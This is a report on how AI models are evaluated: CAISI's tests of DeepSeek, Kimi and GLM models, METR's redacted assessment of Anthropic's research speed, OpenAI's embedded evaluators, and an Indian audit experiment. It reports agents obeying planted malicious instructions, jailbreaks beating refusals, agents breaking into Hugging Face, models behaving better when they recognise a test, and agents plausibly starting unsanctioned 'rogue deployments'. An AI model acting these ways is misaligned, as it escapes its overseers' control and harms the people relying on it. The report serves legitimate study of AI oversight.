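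Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". CAISI published its first such report on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main results:

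- **Capability:** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** An AI agent that used DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in its work.
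- **Jailbreaking:** With a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- **Party narratives:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". That fairly describes the hacking results but not the results in every subject. On Cybench, a hacking test, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0%.

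The cost result depends on which American model is compared with DeepSeek's. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the cheaper American model was OpenAI's small, low-priced GPT-5-mini. It was a reasonable choice because it performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model. But NIST's summary said that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", in the plural.

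Security is even harder to compare because DeepSeek publishes its models' files, so anyone can download a model and run it without the company's filters, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on services their makers control. The comparison is useful to a business choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and an American subscription, but less useful to someone who wants to know how well each company trained its model to refuse.

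Axios wrote that the report could help critics of China in Congress, and the Republican representative Darin LaHood soon cited it in support of banning DeepSeek from government devices.

### Later evaluations and an eight-month gap

CAISI's later reports have been more technical, and the most recent ones give no results on party narratives.

| Published | Model | Capability | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
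| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Four times as many as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind US models | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Not reported |
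| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Well below the leading models at hacking | Not reported |

CAISI estimated the eight-month gap with a method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. It uses the same math as Arena's ranking but compares models with tasks instead of with each other, and a 400-point difference again means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would solve about 76% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

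The length of the gap depends on which tests CAISI used and how it weighted them. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight. It lists only one abstract reasoning test, a set of visual puzzles, which therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but on the puzzles it scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

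DeepSeek did better on the tests it chose to report. CAISI concluded that, by the company's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models only two months older. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek, in its technical paper, compares V4 with models released roughly half a year earlier. DeepSeek and the US government therefore both accepted that V4 was behind, and their estimates of the gap differed by about two months.

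This time CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI said it had excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes results favourable to a Chinese company. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it seemed harder to hijack than the other downloadable models that CAISI tested. CAISI used Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5–10%. Other safeguards were weaker, as GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software for breaking into computers and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI would have had little reason to publish the favourable results if it only wanted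 to discredit Chinese AI.

### Whether Chinese models repeat party narratives

The first DeepSeek report's narrative test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI used more questions and a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the first report's.

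A talking point can be true. A model that says China has greatly reduced poverty is repeating the party's claim, but most economists agree with it. For this reason, the DeepSeek report counted only narratives considered inaccurate or misleading, so a US government body had to judge which of a rival government's claims were true. That will be easy for some claims, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and harder for others, such as claims about who is to blame for tension in the South China Sea.

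Evidence from outside the US government supports the main finding. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a 2023 Chinese government directive requires developers to teach their models to keep to "core socialist values". China Media Project (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai indicating that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released. CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CEPA, a policy institute, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek added unrequested official Chinese positions to its answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove such guidance.

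Evidence published in 2026 weakens the contrast between Chinese and American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in the data developers use to train models. Part of Kimi's 26% score in Chinese may therefore come from its training data rather than from deliberate censorship, although CAISI called the model "highly censored". Comparing Kimi with GPT-5 in Chinese, as CAISI did, helps separate the two causes better than comparing Kimi's scores in Chinese and English.

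The broadest comparison comes from the evaluation company Vals AI. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked 25 models from six countries hundreds of questions and scored their "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed the bodies that had documented the violations. Some American models occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese models leaned less towards Beijing when they worked as coding agents, and models generally leaned less towards Beijing when told that an American company was using them. When models had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected.

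The way a test counts refusals can also change a model's score. Vals lets readers count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. If a model refuses 40% of the questions and averages 0.2 on the rest, its score is 0.12 under the first rule, 0.52 under the second and 0.2 under the third. This choice matters more for DeepSeek's latest model, which refuses many political questions, than for recent Chinese models that rarely refuse. Vals also counts an answer as pro-China if it describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Other tests tend to leave such a standpoint unstated.

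### What governments can do and what they want

A government has advantages as an evaluator. Taxpayers fund CAISI, so unlike Arena, it doesn't need to sell evaluations to the companies it tests. It can also build secret tests with other federal agencies, and a government can pass laws that require companies to cooperate.

Without such work, the public would know little about the safety of many Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. American competitors can fill some of the gap, but they have a commercial interest in the results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano,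 Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's newest model 64–100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.3, published twelve days earlier, also found strong hacking ability, which makes Anthropic's warning about that ability easier to believe.

But the US government also wants American companies to win. NIST calls CAISI key to its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to argue against relying on foreign products. Chinese commentators see such reports as a tool of economic rivalry. In Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the editors of a Chinese journal introduce a translated report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that its list of security threats ultimately serves to lobby the US government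 to hold China back. That is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't refute the 94% success rate for jailbreaks, which anyone with a copy of the model can try to reproduce.

The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model came out. With a three-day deadline, buyers would get warnings sooner, but officials would have little time to find mistakes in the tests and might be reluctant to correct those mistakes after calling the model dangerous.

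CAISI also depends on American developers for access that it doesn't need from Chinese ones. To measure how well the best American models could hack, it tested versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a public website. CAISI could therefore lose some goodwill, and perhaps access, by publishing a harsh report on OpenAI or Anthropic, but not by publishing one on Z.ai. There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason.

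The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on the same American companies for access but has less national pride at stake, because Britain has no independent developer of their size. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only for hacking. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Two governments can more easily agree on whether a model broke into a network than on whether it described Taiwan fairly. The choice of subject still reflects what both governments fear, and neither institute's part of the report covers discrimination or surveillance.

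By July 2026, China's authorities had started to build their own safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. A Chinese state test of political content would start from the rule on "core socialist values", so a model could fail it by giving the answer that passes CAISI's test. The American order on "woke AI" is much narrower than the Chinese rule because it covers only what federal agencies buy, and a company that gives up those sales can ignore it.

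CAISI could make its narrative test more convincing by adding questions on which other countries dispute Washington's official position, such as whether the 2003 invasion of Iraq was legal. It has compared how often Chinese and American models repeat Beijing's claims, but none of the evaluations in the table reports how often either group repeats Washington's.

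## METR, an evaluator that depends on companies for access

METR is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems. It is funded mainly by donations and doesn't charge developers for assessments, so it has no fees to lose if they dislike the results. But it can't examine an unreleased model, or how a company uses one internally, unless the company agrees. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact METR's report, and it used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

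### Donors and rules on conflicts of interest

METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023. It is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists this measure among the outside assessments of GPT-5.

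In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. This is stricter than the policy at Transluce, where such employees supplied 38% of revenue in 2025.

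The ban on donations applies to employees but not to investors. METR thanks donors from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic's March 2025 funding round. A partner in such a firm could gain if Anthropic's value rose, though much less directly than an Anthropic employee who owns shares. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

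Several of METR's funders also support other evaluators. Schmidt Sciences, for example, paid for Epoch AI's pilot set of unsolved mathematics problems. A foundation has less reason than a developer to want a particular model to do well, but if a few foundations lost interest in the risk of people losing control of AI, several evaluators would have to cut their work on it at once.

### What donations cannot buy

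METR needs AI developers to provide computing credits, unreleased models, employees' time and permission to publish. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and METR acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. The $71 million that donors have committed could pay for at least part of its use of public models, but could not buy access to a model that a developer refuses to share.

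For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' "chains of thought", the reasoning a model produces before it answers. They also supplied private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

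Companies would not share such material with an evaluator that leaked it. METR therefore sorts information into six levels of secrecy and gives each unreleased model a code name, such as "playful-panda". New employees rehearse their answers to awkward questions. They may not use non-public information to comment on a developer, and they learn that even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal confidential information. But under these rules, the public hears about a worrying discovery only if it appears in an official report.

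METR has been careful not to claim too much authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that the organisation did not mean to claim that it had "audited anything" or was providing meaningful oversight. Its recent assessments go further than its early tests of single models, but it still has no power to demand a document or stop a release.

### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

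If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than companies or governments can prepare for them. METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and did the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

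The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. A ratio of 1.9 means that if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it now rises by 19.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
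| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

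METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It was much less certain about the 80%, and it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

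*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives other reasons for caution. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, and progress may be slower on work with vague goals. METR's staff also disagreed about some of the evidence. The report adds that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

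It is hard to guess which result Anthropic would have preferred. METR published its report on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding of fast progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, especially since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

### What a notice of redaction tells a reader

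Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report describes in general terms what METR saw but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

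According to METR, Anthropic wanted to hold back confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, because an estimate of how much a new training method helped could show a competitor which line of research to copy, and faster competitors would worsen the danger METR was studying. But Anthropic would have removed the same information if it had cared only about its commercial lead, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of earlier dealings who said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

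A notice of redaction helps keep readers from drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence that remains. Suppose an evaluator has six pieces of evidence for rapid progress and four for slow progress, and the company removes five of the six. The published report then contains one piece for rapid progress and four for slow progress, which would mislead even a careful reader who didn't know about the removal. A reader who sees a notice knows not to count the remaining pieces and can rely instead on the evaluator's overall judgment, which took all ten into account.

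But readers still can't check that judgment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same data differently. A notice also doesn't show that each redaction was necessary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a report Anthropic published in February, states that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

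A notice of redaction also cannot cover evidence that the evaluator never received. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety research and work on making models more capable. It dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report the cancellation because it knew about the plan, but it could not have reported that a document was missing if nobody had mentioned that the document existed.

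### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI offer

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both endorsed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for an evaluator with a small staff to compare companies.

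Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In October, it announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

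Accenture also has the clearest financial conflict, because Anthropic pays it. In December 2025 the two companies announced a separate partnership to sell services based on Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. If Accenture reported unfavourably on Anthropic, it could therefore lose a client and make its own services harder to sell, and METR faces neither risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. In an earlier statement of its principles, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense if a report would show attackers how to get round a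 safeguard, but less sense if the finding is that the company broke a promise.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, with training data, test results and approved employees | Two reports; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
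| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behaviour | Findings subject to OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
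| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Mainly advice for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and temporary desks. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce may publish a list of the requests that OpenAI approved or refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report without redactions, so people outside the company's management can see anything withheld from the public, although the foundation they serve oversees OpenAI.

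The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception by a released model but missed it in an unreleased one, the committee would learn about both results, but the public report could include only the reassuring one.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log of the tests, to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)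 calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the access falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who similarly objected that the evaluators had narrow assignments and no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says that its own access is not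 comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire's work is more like consulting than independent assessment, as Mowshowitz also remarks, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make models safer, but it gives the public less information about whether they are safe.

### Job offers, former employers and rival investors

One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company. METR disclosed that Anthropic made an offer, that the person declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. These were useful precautions, but Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still answer "No" to the relevant question on the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, because the question covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation.

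He gives two other examples of gaps in the checklist. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. The report's checklist does not mention his recent employment at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

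Neither example shows that the work was biased. Former employees can be valuable because they know which records to ask for and where official descriptions differ from daily practice, but they may still own the developer's shares or feel loyal to old colleagues. Someone who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it. METR could reduce that risk by removing anyone in job talks from the assessment, though with fewer than three full-time equivalents at Anthropic, losing one person would have hurt the work.

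Evaluators can also have ties to AI companies through investment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it has kept its shares, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with both companies, and a reader would need to know about both relationships to judge its report.

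### Whether deep access is worth the dependence

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that much of the danger can't be seen from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of a finished model shortly before release, because by then the company may have used the model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

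*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that working on the company's premises can improve security as well as access. It recommends that evaluators stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

METR's own work gives some evidence that access helps. In the Frontier Risk Report, it concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), deep access let it conclude that the risk was limited in this way without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the *Progress Report* partly for its supporters, so it had a reason to present the project favourably.

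*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It pointed out that a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number, which it could do only because it had seen both versions.

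The argument against deep access is that an evaluator may soften its findings to keep it. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This matters especially because readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they depend on METR to object if a company removes too much.

METR's public record doesn't suggest that it avoids criticizing companies. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected, for instance, to an employee survey's small sample and framing. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data that METR called "unprecedented". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk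 of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These examples show that METR can criticise Anthropic and be invited back, but not what it decided to leave out of its reports. They may also not generalise well to other evaluators, because METR is unusually well known. Amodei named it as a suitable evaluator in his September essay, so shutting it out after a harsh report would embarrass Anthropic. A developer could stop inviting a small evaluator without anyone noticing. It could also keep inviting a critic but narrow the next assignment, which would attract less attention than refusing access.

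On the evidence so far, METR's findings have gained more from access to companies than they have visibly lost from dependence on them. METR could not have estimated Anthropic's speed without internal data, and Anthropic didn't prevent it from publishing a conclusion that contradicted the tone of Anthropic's own report. An evaluator could make softened wording easier to detect by giving an independent body a copy of its draft before the company reads it. Transluce's agreement provides for an unredacted final report, which would show what OpenAI removed but not what Transluce itself toned down while drafting.

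## Rules for who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR refuses money from AI companies, but it can study only what they agree to show it. An evaluator that the companies also chose and paid would have more to lose by reporting unwelcome results. Lawmakers, industry bodies and researchers have proposed rules on who chooses evaluators, who pays them, what they may see and who controls publication. The strongest evidence that such rules can change what evaluators report comes from pollution control in India.

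### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which measures pollutants on three visits and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their certification, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

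*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

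Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, that figure fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement was not only due to the new rules attracting more honest firms.

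Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern is probably due to the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to fear accurate reports. The regulator seldom took severe action over small violations, but a reading more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut over 70% of the time.

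Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also support one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who faced repeat measurements might still underreport pollution to be hired again. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose sharply at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year might explain part of the rise. The experiment therefore supports the whole package, but is much weaker evidence for a central fund without checks.

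### What carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same in both fields. Duflo and colleagues write that in every audit market they know of, the audited company hires the auditor directly. They also cite a study that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

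Gujarat's system depended on a measurement that anyone with the right equipment could repeat. AI has few such measurements. Epoch AI and OpenAI may have got such different FrontierMath scores for o3 only because they tested it under different conditions. An accuracy bonus would penalize honest evaluators unless everyone first agreed on the test settings.

Such an agreement is possible for automated tests. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model and falsifies five of the results. If a second body repeats ten of the 50 tests, chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the falsified ones. That risk may be enough to deter an evaluator that stands to lose its accreditation. The method works less well for METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, because reasonable analyses of the same data gave widely different answers.

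The small number of AI companies is another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI developers assumed that its rules on the most advanced models would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. With so few companies and only a handful of specialised evaluators, even random assignment would soon pair the same evaluator and company again. Changing evaluators often would also waste time, since a new one may need weeks to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

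An AI evaluator also needs more cooperation than a pollution auditor does. An auditor with a sampling kit can learn most of what matters about a factory's waste water in a day, but METR can't use its donors' money to buy access to a developer's internal models and records. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, about 30% of plants in the study submitted none in a given year, and the new rules did not noticeably change that.

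### The EU's code and its own evaluators

Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on outside evaluators. A developer that signs the Code must have qualified, independent evaluators assess its model, and must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and a version with few safeguards. It doesn't need outside evaluators if an earlier assessment has shown a comparable model to be safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

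The developer therefore chooses its evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal because few organisations do this work and the developer has some influence over how hard it is to find one. An evaluator might decline, for example, if the company offers only two weeks of access or demands control over the report. The developer also writes the public version of its model report, which need only be a summary with high-level descriptions of the results, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

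The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission picks experts through an open call, from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through public procurement. Another regulation provides for the Commission to pay panel members under its own rules. This is the closest of all the AI arrangements to Gujarat's, because a public authority chooses and pays the evaluator, but it lacks Gujarat's random assignment and repeat measurements.

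The Commission can demand as much access as a developer gives its own employees, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Epoch AI could not require this when it had to send OpenAI its held-back FrontierMath questions. The developer can object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it.

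The rules on experts' independence are looser. The Commission must "take into account" an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone. In April, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compared an earlier draft with the rules of other EU agencies. The medicines agency looks back three years, and the food safety agency requires experts to declare interests from the past five. Both publish the declarations. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also pointed out that the draft didn't require experts to declare their interests, which the final version does.

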